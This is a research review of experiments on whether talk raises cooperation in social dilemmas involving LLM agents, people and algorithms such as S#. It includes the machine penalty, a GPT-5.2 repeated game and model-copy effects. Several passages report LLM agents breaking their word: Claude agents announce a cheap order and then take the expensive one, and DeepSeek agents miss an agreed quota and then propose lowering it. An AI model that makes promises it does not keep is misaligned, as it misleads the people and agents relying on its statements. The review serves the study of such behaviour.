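| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | Trust (37%), appeals to collective gains (17%) |

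GPT-5 agents came closest to creating institutions. One proposed that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it a turn in advance, which would remove the fear of a surprise attack. GPT-5 agents also argued openly for attacking, and they usually attacked.

Overall, attacks fell from 65% of games without talk to 42.5% with it. Chupilkin attributes the fall to the messages, in which agents built shared expectations, proposed rules and reinforced trust. The timing contradicts this, because an agent could read its partner's message only in the following period, and 51 of the 52 attacks without talk and 33 of the 34 with talk came in the first period. So the whole 22.5-point difference arose before any agent had read a message from its partner.

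Something else in the talk condition must have made the agents more peaceful. They wrote a message in both conditions, but they knew the partner would see it only in the talk condition. Expecting to talk may have been enough, or the description of a public channel may have made the situation sound more cooperative. After the first period, messages had almost nothing left to improve, since only one more attack occurred in each condition. Most of the language about trust and partnership comes from games that were already peaceful.

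### A rule, the majority or a number

An agent that contributes 20 tokens after a discussion may be following a norm, copying what most of the others do, or repeating a number it has just read. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only in situations where they would lead to different actions. An agent that copies the majority should do so even if nobody has stated a rule, and an agent that repeats numbers should respond to any number, whatever it refers to. An agent that follows a norm should contribute a different amount when circumstances change and the old number no longer serves the norm's purpose.

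In the fishing conversation between DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, the proposed limit was 10 tons, the other four agents had caught 10 tons, and "10 tons" was in the text. GPT-4o-mini's restraint therefore doesn't show which of these three it was following.

The first month's catch of 60 tons left 40, which grew to 80. If all five agents had then kept to 10 tons each per month, the lake would have held 60 tons at the start of the third month and 20 at the start of the fourth, when they would have emptied it. The groups with four DeepSeek agents survived for a year and averaged about 8 tons per agent per month, so some of their members must have caught less than 10 tons as the groups adapted the limit to the state of the lake.

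Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average, about as long as a group would last if it stuck to 10 tons. Sticking to that number would explain the collapse, but so would other kinds of overfishing.

Piatti and colleagues also tested the effect of information without an agreement by telling each agent in its prompt how much everyone could take before the resource began to shrink. Average survival rose by four months, so some of the benefit of discussion may come from one competent agent working out the limit and sharing it with the others.

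With the added sentence, groups of Llama-3-70B agents survived all 12 months in the fishing and river versions but still destroyed the pasture in the first month. This suggests the agents did not simply repeat the figure they saw, because the mathematics was the same in all three versions and copying the limit should have worked in each.

Agents can also repeat a rule in conversation without acting on it. Curvo and colleagues reproduce a discussion from a version in which five DeepSeek-V3 agents share a house and must take out the rubbish. The agents had agreed to take out at least 15 units each, but they took out 7, 11, 10, 14 and 8. Three of them then proposed, in almost identical words, lowering the minimum to 12.

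The best evidence that agents follow the majority comes from the Hierarchical Game. With both channels open, Qwen gave 5.7 tokens a round when grouped with four copies of itself. When one Qwen agent joined four Claude agents, the group averaged 19.5, so Qwen must have given at least 17.5, since no agent could give more than 20. In groups of five different models that included both Qwen and Grok, both models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round. Qwen seems to have given a lot only when most of the others did.

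Seyedin and colleagues call this the contagion of a social norm. Conditional cooperators would behave the same way without discussion if they could see how much the group had given. All the mixed groups could talk, so it is unclear whether Qwen needed to hear the Claude agents' rule or only to see the resulting contributions.

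## Judging the partner: people facing machines, and models facing models

Each side also learns something about its partner from a conversation. In the Amsterdam experiment, He and colleagues attributed up to 74% of the effect of talk to judgements about the partner. People usually know before a conversation starts if their partner is a machine, and they may treat it differently however well it talks.

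### Promises made to computers

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma Experiment on Cooperation with People and Human-Like Computers* (Kiesler, Sproull and Waters, 1996), participants played against either a computer or a person working for the experimenters. After a discussion in the first round, most participants proposed cooperating. Overall, they broke more promises to computers than to people, although they kept their promises to a text-only computer as often as to a person. They kept them less often with a more human-like computer. Cooperation fell sharply when a partner of either kind avoided discussion.

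Talk affected people even when their partner was a 1990s computer program, but they felt less bound by their promises to it. The human-like computer also did worse than the plain one, which is a reason to doubt that a machine gets more cooperation simply by seeming more like a person.

*When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) reports more similar responses to human and AI partners. When a partner proposed cooperation and kept its word round after round, about 60% to 80% of participants proposed, promised and chose cooperation too, whether the partner was a person or an AI. Participants could see that their partner kept its commitments, so they may have been responding to its record more than to its messages.

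### The machine penalty

People cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine, a drop called the machine penalty. It is clearest in one-shot games without talk. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a person, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

These people held back even though they already expected the machine to cooperate, so a reassuring conversation would have told them little. It might even have drawn their attention to the fact that they could safely exploit their partner. Reassurance could have solved the problem if they had held back because they distrusted the machine.

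Not everyone cooperates less with machines than with people. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 604 participants in the United States with 600 in Japan, using a one-shot trust game and a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that cooperation, trust and fairness all fell when ChatGPT made the decisions for a human partner, even though the outcome still affected that partner. So people can't be exploiting machines only because a machine has no use for money.

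Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, tested whether people cooperate differently depending on what they are told their partner is. Each of the 30 participants played 50 rounds against each of three partners, described as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo, but the description affected most measures of cooperation. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain.

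### A repeated game against GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos tested whether talk still raises cooperation when people know they are playing against a language model. Each of the 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Three groups played against GPT-5.2, which began every game with no memory of the previous ones. One of these groups could not chat, one chatted once before each game, and one chatted before every round. A fourth group played against other people and chatted before every round.

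| Partner and chat | Participants | Participants' cooperation, all rounds | First round of each game | Last three games | Joint cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 48.9% | 57.7% | 54.8% | 45.3% |
| AI, one chat per game | 72 | 84.1% | 91.5% | 84.0% | 81.2% |
| AI, chat every round | 54 | 84.7% | 88.9% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| Person, chat every round | 54 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 80.0% | 69.0% |

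One chat with an AI partner raised participants' cooperation by 35 percentage points. In the Konstanz experiment, where both players were people, one chat raised it by 53 points, but from a lower starting rate of 26%. The effects are almost the same as a share of the possible increase to full cooperation, at 69% with the AI and 71% between people. This similarity may be partly coincidence, because the noise in the Konstanz experiment made cooperation riskier.

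Chatting before every round added less than one point, compared with 11 at Konstanz. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that the AI was so cooperative that later conversations had nothing to repair. The absence of noise would explain the result equally well, because no false signal could damage an agreement. The small benefit of repeated chat therefore doesn't show that people talk to machines differently.

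### Did the chat reveal a cooperative partner?

Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of 98% to 100% of games, so chat could hardly raise that rate. The rise in first-round cooperation came from the human participants. Cooperation broke down in 64% of games without chat, and the human defected first in nearly all of those games.

These defections were expensive. Without chat, GPT-5.2's choices mostly fitted tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, someone who always cooperates earns 150 points over a game of average length, while someone who always defects earns 105. The difference is worth £3.60 if that game is chosen for payment. Even a selfish participant who understood how GPT-5.2 played would have cooperated, so the effect of chat needn't have depended on guilt or a sense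 of obligation.

Participants without chat seem to have worked some of this out by playing. Their joint cooperation rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. Over the same games, the gain in joint cooperation from one chat remained large but fell from 45 percentage points to 30, although Anwar and Georgalos describe the effect of chat as one that does not fade with experience. If experience can partly replace a conversation, people probably learned something from the conversation about how the AI would play.

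The messages fit this explanation. In the treatments with chat before every round, participants asked about their partner's strategy in 30% of their contributions to a chat with the AI and 17% with a person. They also discussed credibility more often with the AI (12% against 2%). Between people, the typical contribution was two words long. However, people had 120 seconds to chat with the AI and 40 seconds with each other, and the AI's long messages may have prompted longer answers.

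### Strategies, promises and threats

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies participants used. They fitted a mixture of six fixed strategies, including constant defection and tit-for-tat, to the participants' choices, allowing for occasional slips. Without chat, the estimate was 40% constant defection and 40% grim trigger. With one chat, constant defection almost disappeared and grim trigger rose to 56%.

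When participants chatted with their partner before every round, an estimated 40% played tit-for-tat against a person and 0% did against the AI. An estimated 15% cooperated unconditionally with a person, compared with 40% with the AI. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with other people but cooperate unconditionally with the AI.

The estimates do not support so strong a conclusion. Even against the AI, strategies that respond to the partner's behaviour made up 54% of the total. The 25-point rise in unconditional cooperation was also statistically uncertain (p = 0.062). Moreover, someone who always cooperates and someone who plays tit-for-tat behave identically until their partner defects. Only 16% of rounds with the AI came after a defection by either side, so most of the data could not distinguish the two strategies. As Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge, the estimates show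 which strategies fit the choices, and people might have acted differently if the AI had defected more.

There is some direct evidence that participants were lenient. When the AI defected in the treatment with repeated chat, they declined to punish it in 68% of cases. But the AI rarely defected first, and a participant who had done so might accept one round of retaliation without being an unconditional cooperator.

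The paper also reports that participants kept their promises to cooperate more often than they carried out their threats. Speakers who said they would cooperate as long as their partner did followed through in 94% of cases with one chat and 98% with repeated chat. Speakers who threatened to punish a defection did so in only 50% of the 108 cases in which the partner then defected.

These percentages pool both sides' messages, but the AI made nearly all of the conditional promises and threats. Based on the paper's shares for each kind of message, participants made only about 23 of the 441 conditional promises in the one-chat treatment. They made about 14 of the 108 threats in the repeated-chat treatment, so at least 94 came from GPT-5.2. The contrast between promises and threats therefore mostly reflects the AI's behavior. The threats it didn't carry out may not have been bluffs, since the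 two sides could talk again after a defection and agree to start afresh.

### Did talk remove the machine penalty?

With chat before every round, participants cooperated 8.4 points more with the AI than with a person (p = 0.051). In the last three games, the difference was only 3 points and could easily have been chance. The gap in joint cooperation was larger, at 14 points, but it exaggerates how much more participants cooperated with the AI, because joint cooperation also depends on the partner's choices and the AI cooperated more than people did.

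Anwar and Georgalos conclude that the machine penalty disappears with communication. Their experiment shows no sign of a penalty when people can chat, but it can't show that there was one without chat, because no participants played against other people in silence. We therefore don't know whether cooperation with a silent person would have been higher than the 49% seen with a silent AI. For the same reason, the experiment can't compare the effect of communicating with a machine to the effect of communicating with a person.

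Participants who chatted with the AI were at a laboratory in Lancaster, while those who played against the silent AI or another person were at one in Birmingham, which also complicates the comparison. Both laboratories recruited undergraduates with the same procedures, and a difference between them is unlikely to explain a 35-point effect. That difference, or the longer chats with the AI, could more easily explain an 8-point one.

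Crandall and colleagues, who concealed whether the partner was a person or a machine, had earlier found that talk raised cooperation with a machine to human levels. Anwar and Georgalos found that people cooperated no less with a machine than with a person even when they knew which they were facing, but this result comes from one model and one prompt, in a repeated game where exploiting the partner was usually a mistake.

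### Fair, selfish and cooperative machines

A player does gain by exploiting a cooperative machine when the two will not meet again. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, studied this case with 1,152 Chinese students. Each student played ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner each time. Before choosing, each side sent two messages. Half of the students knew whether their partners were people or machines, and the results below are for that half.

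The machines were GPT-4 agents with one of three personas. Cooperative agents aimed for the best joint result, and selfish agents aimed for their own best result. Fair agents aimed to avoid unequal outcomes but put slightly more weight on their own payoff than on the partner's. Agents were not prompted to cooperate, defect, or keep a promise.

The students cooperated with fair agents about as much as with people. Their cooperation was about half a standard deviation lower with cooperative agents and nearly a full standard deviation lower with selfish ones. The cooperative agents consistently cooperated and kept their promises. The students rated them as more trustworthy than people, but many took advantage of their reliability.

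This is consistent with the results for GPT-5.2, which was also highly cooperative. GPT-5.2 retaliated when participants defected, and they had to keep playing with it. Judging a partner accurately can raise cooperation in a repeated game, because learning that the partner reciprocates gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate. It can lower cooperation in a one-shot game, where learning that the partner will cooperate regardless only makes defection safer.

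People also broke their promises more often to every kind of agent than to other people, as they had with computers in 1996. Wang and colleagues report the differences as effect sizes, which imply that the share of broken promises was at most about 11 percentage points higher with fair agents, 23 with cooperative agents and 35 with selfish ones. Students still cooperated as much overall with fair agents as with people, partly because they reached more agreements with them.

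### Does it help if a machine sometimes breaks its word?

Fair agents occasionally broke their promises, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this made them seem more like people, who cooperate but withdraw if they expect to be exploited. Across all the agents, human cooperation first rose with the rate at which agents broke promises and then fell. If x is that rate, the published coefficients give a curve that peaks where

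2.87 − 19.30x + 17.88x² = 0, or x ≈ 0.18.

People cooperated most, according to this curve, with agents that broke about 18% of their promises.

The curve combines three personas that differed in much more than how often they broke promises. They also reasoned differently and wrote different messages, and any of these differences could have made the fair agents more successful. Wang and colleagues say that their results are correlations. One could test their explanation by taking otherwise identical agents and making some of them break a random 18% of their promises.

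The students' beliefs about other people may matter more. After the games, they could earn a bonus by correctly estimating how often other participants in their treatment had cooperated. Students playing fair agents gave the highest estimates, above even those of students playing other people. These estimates were also the best predictor of a student's own cooperation. Students who thought that everyone else cooperated with the machine may have felt that they should too, but students who cooperated may equally have assumed that others did the same.

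All the students could talk, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of communication. It does show that fluent conversation is not enough to secure cooperation. Selfish and cooperative agents also persuaded people to agree to cooperate, but those people then cooperated much less than they would have with a human partner.

### Comparing the effect of talk on both kinds of partner

In *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) tested whether talk helps as much with machines as with people. Their 192 participants played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a person or a language model, with or without talk. Talking about cooperation increased the likelihood of cooperation by 88%, equally for both kinds of partner. Cooperation with the language model remained about 10 to 15 percentage points lower than with people.

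The 88% increase could be in either the probability or the odds of cooperation. If the cooperation rate started at 50%, an 88% increase in the probability would raise it to 94%, while the same increase in the odds would raise it to 65%. In either case, talk raised cooperation with both kinds of partner, but the machine penalty remained.

The finding that the effects were equal is imprecise. If the groups were the same size, each had 48 people, and the difference between the two effects has a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points. Talk could have worked considerably better with people than with the machine, or the reverse, without the experiment detecting it.

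Still, this is the most direct evidence that the communication effect holds when people know their partner is a machine. The persistent penalty also fits Wang and colleagues' results. In one-shot games, people can believe that a machine will cooperate and still feel freer to exploit it. Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty in a game where even a selfish player had good reason to cooperate.

### When the partner is a copy

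An agent playing against another instance of its own model can use its own inclinations as evidence of what its partner will do. If the two respond alike to the same situation, an agent inclined to cooperate has some reason to expect its partner to cooperate too.

Suppose the agent thinks its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability s. In the prisoner's dilemma that Anwar and Georgalos used, cooperating has an average payoff of 30s, and defecting has an average payoff of 17s + 37(1 − s), or 37 − 20s. Cooperating has the higher average payoff if s is above 0.74.

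Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter argued that two players who know they reason identically should both cooperate, and called this superrationality. David Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), rejected that kind of argument. One player's choice may be excellent evidence of the other's but does not cause it, and defecting earns more whatever the other does.

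Language models add a complication because they normally choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model cooperates 80% of the time in response to a particular prompt. Two copies that choose independently will make the same choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). But if an agent already knows the 80% figure, it learns nothing more about its partner from its own choice, since the partner is 80% likely to cooperate whatever the agent chooses. Defecting then looks better even to someone who accepts Hofstadter's argument. An agent can learn about its partner from its own inclination only if it doesn't already know how their model usually behaves.

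Talk can still matter between copies of the same model, because they may have different instructions, have seen different histories, or have settled on different plans by chance. In the experiment by Buscemi and colleagues, for example, a selfish agent revealed its assigned personality by announcing that it would defect.

In this experiment's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, English messages somewhat raised cooperation between selfish agents, but numerical messages did not. This is evidence against the idea that copies can understand each other without ordinary language, though they may have shared a private way of signalling cooperation that they did not find or did not use.

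When agents are alike, their messages can also become less credible. In the first round of the diner's dilemma, all the Claude agents said they would order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. An agent that expected the others to behave as it did would have ignored their announcements.

### Copies that choose alike

Groups of copies of the same model often behave uniformly without any talk. In the Hierarchical Game that Seyedin and colleagues ran, silent groups nearly always contributed something when the agents were copies of any of three models, while silent groups of Qwen agents never did. If a model leans strongly towards one choice in a given situation, all its copies will tend to make that choice, so these agents need not have reasoned about being copies.

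This uniformity limits what an experiment with copies can show. If a model's copies already cooperate without talking, talk can hardly raise their cooperation rate, however closely they attend to one another's messages. The average effect across the six models therefore combines models in which talk greatly raised cooperation, such as Grok, with models whose cooperation rate could barely change.

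Grok's increase also shows that copies of a model may not be able to predict how talk will affect them. Each agent's behaviour changed after it received messages that it might well have written itself. Ideal reasoners might have reached the same conclusion without communicating, but a proposal in the text a language model is responding to can make a large difference, even if it comes from a copy.

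### Similar but not identical models

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) treated similarity as a matter of degree. They studied all 276 possible pairs of 23 open-weight models, including each model paired with itself. Researchers can inspect the internal workings of such models, which in this study had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

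To measure similarity, the researchers gave both models the same texts and recorded the numbers, called activations, that each layer produced. Two models score highly if texts that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. The researchers compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and averaged the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a model paired with itself scores below 1, because its early layers differ from its later ones.

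The pairs played four games that the researchers classed as cooperative:

- In a word-guessing game, one agent gave a one-word hint and the other guessed the secret word.
- In a public goods game, each dollar contributed returned 65 cents to each of the two players.
- In a division game, each agent demanded part of a dollar, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than a dollar.
- In a number game, each agent tried to choose two-thirds of the average of the two numbers.

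More similar pairs did better. In the word-guessing game, which had 26 words, the most similar pair made an estimated 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pair. The relationship between similarity and cooperation remained when Potter and colleagues controlled for model size and differences in performance.

Only the public goods game is a social dilemma in the sense used here. In the word-guessing game, both players benefit from a correct guess, so success shows that similar models can interpret each other's hints, not that they would refrain from exploiting a partner. The number game mainly tests whether an agent can predict its partner's choice.

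The strongest associations involved the models' early layers. Potter and colleagues think this may reflect a shared grasp of words and meanings. Similar models could then coordinate more easily through talk, because each would be more likely to understand a message as the other intended. But the experiment did not vary whether the agents could communicate. In the three repeated games, every agent saw its partner's choice and reasoning after each round, so we can't tell whether talk helps similar pairs more or makes up for the differences between dissimilar ones.

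A shared brand name also doesn't reliably show that two models are similar. Pairs from the same family were usually more alike than other pairs, but the least similar pair was two Gemma 3 models of different sizes. This is a problem for experiments that sort agents by developer, including those on mixed groups in which models seemed to treat announcements differently.

### Recognising a copy

An agent can tell from a message that its partner is a copy only if it can recognise its own model's writing. The evidence that language models can do this is mixed. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own texts from those of people and other models better than chance. Models trained to get better at this also rated their own texts more favourably.

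In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) asked ten models to write questions and then pick out their own answers from several. They found no general or consistent ability among the models to recognize their own answers. The models tended to choose the answer they judged best, whichever model had written it. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither involved a social dilemma.

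An agent could instead learn from its instructions that it is facing a copy. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models in a repeated public goods game that they were playing against either another AI agent or themselves. This changed how much the models cooperated, although the rules and payoffs were the same. Models, like people, can therefore respond to what they are told about their partner as well as to its behaviour. An experiment on talk between copies should describe the partner the same way with and without messages, or researchers may mistake the effect of the description for the effect of talk.

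## What a message changes inside different kinds of agent

Telling a language model that it is playing against itself can change its choice because those words become part of the text it uses to generate that choice. A partner's message can affect its choice for the same reason. A learning agent or a programmed algorithm has no such text, so a message has to affect its behaviour in some other way.

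### Symbols that start with no meaning

A learning agent is typically a neural network that takes its partner's last message as one of its inputs. Before training, the symbols in the message affect its choices arbitrarily. A symbol acquires meaning only if the speaker learns to choose it based on information it has and the listener learns to act on the symbol, and neither habit is rewarded without the other.

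In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Kris Cao and colleagues tested whether this happens. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each had its own private value for each item. They took turns proposing a split, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they didn't agree within a limit of four to ten turns, both got nothing. In one condition they could exchange strings of arbitrary symbols but couldn't see each other's proposals, so the symbols were an agent's only information about the split it was accepting.

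Self-interested agents learned from their own reward, while prosocial agents learned from the sum of both agents' rewards. The table shows the joint reward as a share of the maximum.

| Agents | No messages | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

The symbols did not help the self-interested agents, which mostly repeated a single symbol whatever the items were. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to recover the agents' private values from the messages. For the self-interested pairs, it got 25% of the second agent's values right, compared with 20% from a blank transcript. For the prosocial pairs, it got 81% right for the second agent and 26% for the first. One agent had become the speaker and the other the listener, without being assigned these roles.

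Cao and colleagues take the self-interested agents' failure as support for the theory that talk breaks down when interests diverge. But the agents' interests partly overlapped, since both gain if each takes the items it values more, and Crawford and Sobel showed that talk can carry some information in such cases. The training method may also have contributed to the failure. Prosocial agents with both symbols and visible proposals could have ignored the proposals and done as well as those with symbols alone. Instead they did worse than agents with no messages, which Cao and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training. If training can fail to produce a useful language even for agents with identical interests, it can surely fail to do so for self-interested ones.

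This was also a negotiation game, so the joint reward isn't a cooperation rate. The 2020 survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* describes similar negative results for plain cheap talk in sequential social dilemmas, where agents cooperate or defect through a series of moves.

Even a successful language may not spread. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten partners. A language emerged in only one setting, and there the partners used the symbols differently, with correlations between their patterns of use ranging from about −0.23 to 0.27. A learner that fails to develop a language never reaches the point of deciding whether to believe a message, so its failure is weak evidence about whether talk would help agents that already have a language.

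### Signals that spread by imitation

In evolutionary models of cheap talk, each player follows a fixed rule, and successful rules spread because other players copy them. These models leave out learning within the agent.

In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026), each player follows a rule with three parts: whether to send a signal, what to do if the partner signals, and what to do if the partner is silent. Each part has two options, so there are eight rules. After the signals, each player can incur a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b. Every rule also carries a small reasoning cost γ, except the two simplest, which are to signal and always cooperate, or to stay silent and always defect.

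Two players who follow the rule "signal, then cooperate only with partners who signal" earn b − c − γ each. A deceiver who signals and always defects earns b − γ against such a player, which is c more. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, deceivers spread until the signal no longer predicts cooperation. But two deceivers who meet earn −γ each, while a silent defector earns 0 against a deceiver. Once few cooperators are left to deceive, silent defectors earn more than deceivers, so signalling dies out as well.

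Cooperators can survive if players mostly meet their neighbours, because cooperators in a cluster earn b − c − γ each time they meet one another. Song and colleagues simulated 2,500 players on a grid and on other networks. When players never changed rules at random, populations mostly ended up all cooperating or all defecting. Average cooperation was highest when players adopted a random rule in about one in a thousand updates. When everyone could meet everyone, cooperation failed completely without these random changes and barely rose with them.

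In this model, a signal means "I will cooperate" only while most of the players who send it do cooperate. No player has to understand it. It can lose that meaning and regain it as the mix of rules changes, whereas the words of a promise in English keep their meaning even if many speakers are lying.

### A message that removes options

The designers of S#, the algorithm with programmed speech, decided in advance how a message would affect its choices. Its silent version, S++, did best overall when Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms across a wide range of two-player games.

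S++ chooses among 13 strategies. Ten of them follow a joint plan for the two players, and five of those ten also punish a partner who departs from the plan. The algorithm estimates the highest payoff each strategy could bring and keeps those that reach its aspiration level, α, the average payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable. It follows one of these strategies for m rounds, earning an average of R per round, and then updates α:

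new α = λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R, where λ lies between 0 and 1.

If α is 3, R is 1 and λᵐ is 0.9, the new level is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Poor results therefore gradually lower the level, which brings back strategies whose payoffs had looked too low.

S# considers only strategies that reach α, and it narrows these to the ones that fit the partner's proposal. If none fit, it ignores the proposal and chooses from all the strategies that reach α. A partner's proposal can therefore influence which acceptable outcome S# aims for, but can't make it choose a strategy that falls short of α. Only the payoffs S# receives can lower α.

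Each strategy has a small state machine, a table that links events in the game to the stock phrases S# sends. S# typically carries out the plans it proposes because they come from the strategy it is already following.

In the final experiment, 66 people played three repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma, with each other and with S#. When they were allowed to talk, they could send only the phrases available to S#. Talk doubled joint cooperation between people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# that couldn't talk cooperated as often as people who could, and when the copies could talk, they cooperated far more consistently.

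So S# depends on talk much more with people than with copies of itself. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* likewise reports that, without talk, S# often fails to establish cooperation with people but does substantially better with like-minded machines.

An early version of S# spoke but ignored what its partner said. In a game about sharing a set of blocks, it earned substantially more with people when it could talk. Since messages didn't affect its choices, any improvement must have begun with a change in what the people did. When copies of the full S# played each other, speaking and listening both helped.

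Copies of S# also did better than pairs of people who could talk. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to people breaking off cooperation once it was established and failing to keep some promises. They estimate that people who did neither would have cooperated nearly as often as the copies. The estimate depends on everything else people did staying the same, which is unlikely because their partners would have had fewer betrayals to react to.

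### Text that shifts the next word

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it must answer A or B, its inclination at that moment is p, the probability of A. A message changes p by adding to the text the model is responding to, but it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Unlike S#, a language model has no programmed links between particular words and particular moves.

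Lorè and colleagues measured this in four small models. Pairs of agents running on the same model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, a snowdrift game or a harmony game. In the snowdrift game, a player's best choice is the opposite of the partner's. In the harmony game, cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. Each game had six versions, including a neutral one, one about competing firms and one about close friends. For each combination of model, game and version, 100 pairs played with messages and another 100 without, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

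The main measure was switching, the share of rounds in which an agent changed its action from the round before. It fell from 63.8% without messages to 18.9% with them. Messages made play reliably steadier in 71 of the 96 comparisons and reliably less steady in five, all five in the versions about friends or a work team. The other 20 showed no reliable difference.

| Model | Switching, no messages | Switching, messages | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, no messages | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, messages |
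|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | 44% | 91% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | 48% | 76% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | 70% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | 72% | 82% |

The average mostly reflects Qwen and Granite. Without messages, 92% of Qwen agents and 83% of Granite agents changed their action in every round. This was probably not a strategy, because in the harmony and snowdrift games, most of the pairs that alternated perfectly both chose A in one round and both chose B in the next. Tit-for-tat wouldn't explain this pattern, since two tit-for-tat players who began with the same action would never switch. Lorè and colleagues suggest that these models may tend to avoid repeating the letter they just wrote, though the experiment can't confirm it.

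An agent that defects in every round never switches, so steadier play isn't necessarily more cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation also rose, by 23 percentage points on average. But an agent that alternates for ten rounds cooperates in exactly half of them, so the cooperation rates without messages, 44% for Qwen and 48% for Granite, mostly reflect alternation rather than willingness to cooperate. Falcon and Gemma are a better guide to what talk adds for agents that don't alternate, and their cooperation rose by about 10 points.

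The agents also weren't allowed to make the kind of promise that mattered so much in Amsterdam. Under their instructions, they could appeal to mutual benefit in a message but not disclose their choice by saying, for example, "I will choose A".

An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers rules out random sampling as the cause of the alternation. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) ran the same models in the prisoner's dilemma and repeated the test with the temperature set to zero, which removes random sampling by making a model always choose its most probable answer. Without messages, Qwen and Granite agents still played unsteadily in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and version. Messages removed the unsteadiness completely in nine of these and mostly in the other two. In the version about friends, however, Falcon and Gemma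 were perfectly steady without messages and became less so with them.

Lorè and Heydari also placed 50 agents in networks and let each send one word to all its neighbours. One-word messages had raised cooperation among the larger models in Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, but in Lorè and Heydari's random network they slightly increased the instability of Qwen and Gemma. Whole sentences had no clear effect on either model.

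### Drift and uncertainty

An agent can switch because it is undecided in each round or because it is confident of different things in different rounds. Lorè and colleagues separate the two. Suppose the probability of choosing A is p in one round and q in the next. If the model draws each choice independently, the chance that the two choices differ is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = (q − p)² + [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)].

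The squared term is probability drift, the change in the agent's inclination between rounds. The terms in square brackets are action uncertainty, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to choose either action. If p and q are both 0.5, the chance of switching is 50% and all of it comes from uncertainty. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.05, the chance is 90.5%, of which 81 points come from drift and 9.5 from uncertainty. Uncertainty can't contribute more than 50 points, so a chance of switching above 50% always involves some drift.

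To find out what in a message reduces switching, the researchers took decisions from games with messages and recalculated p after changing only the latest message. The dummy text consisted of unrelated facts, such as the colour of the sky. The table shows how many percentage points expected switching fell compared with deleting the message, so a negative number means more switching.

| Text in place of the latest message | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
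|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| The partner's message, labelled as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Dummy text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Dummy text, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Both the content of a message and its apparent sender affected Qwen. The partner's real message steadied Qwen by 12.9 points, of which 4.2 came from less drift in its inclination and 8.7 from less uncertainty. Dummy text reduced uncertainty by 6.4 points but drift by less than one. The real message lost most of its effect when it carried the agent's own name. It seems that almost any extra text reduces Qwen's uncertainty, while a relevant message from a partner also reduces drift.

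Showing Qwen its own message under its partner's name had almost the same effect as showing it a message the partner had written. Qwen therefore can't have been getting much information about its particular partner from what it read, although the two agents were copies and may have written similar messages.

Facts about the sky affected Falcon as much as a real message did. The latest message had almost no effect on Gemma and Granite, yet over whole games, messages reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 points. That effect must have built up through earlier messages, the agent's own writing or the changed history of play. The replays are a limited test because they start from games with messages, where the agents had mostly stopped alternating.

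In a second set of replays, the same words had opposite effects depending on what the partner had just done. The researchers inserted one of two standard messages, a friendly one saying that the partner would pursue the mutually beneficial outcome or a selfish one saying that it would put its own score first. Compared with the friendly message, the selfish one raised Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 points after the partner had chosen A and lowered it by 24.3 points after the partner had chosen B. The effect reversed in the same way for Granite.

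### Removing one direction from the model

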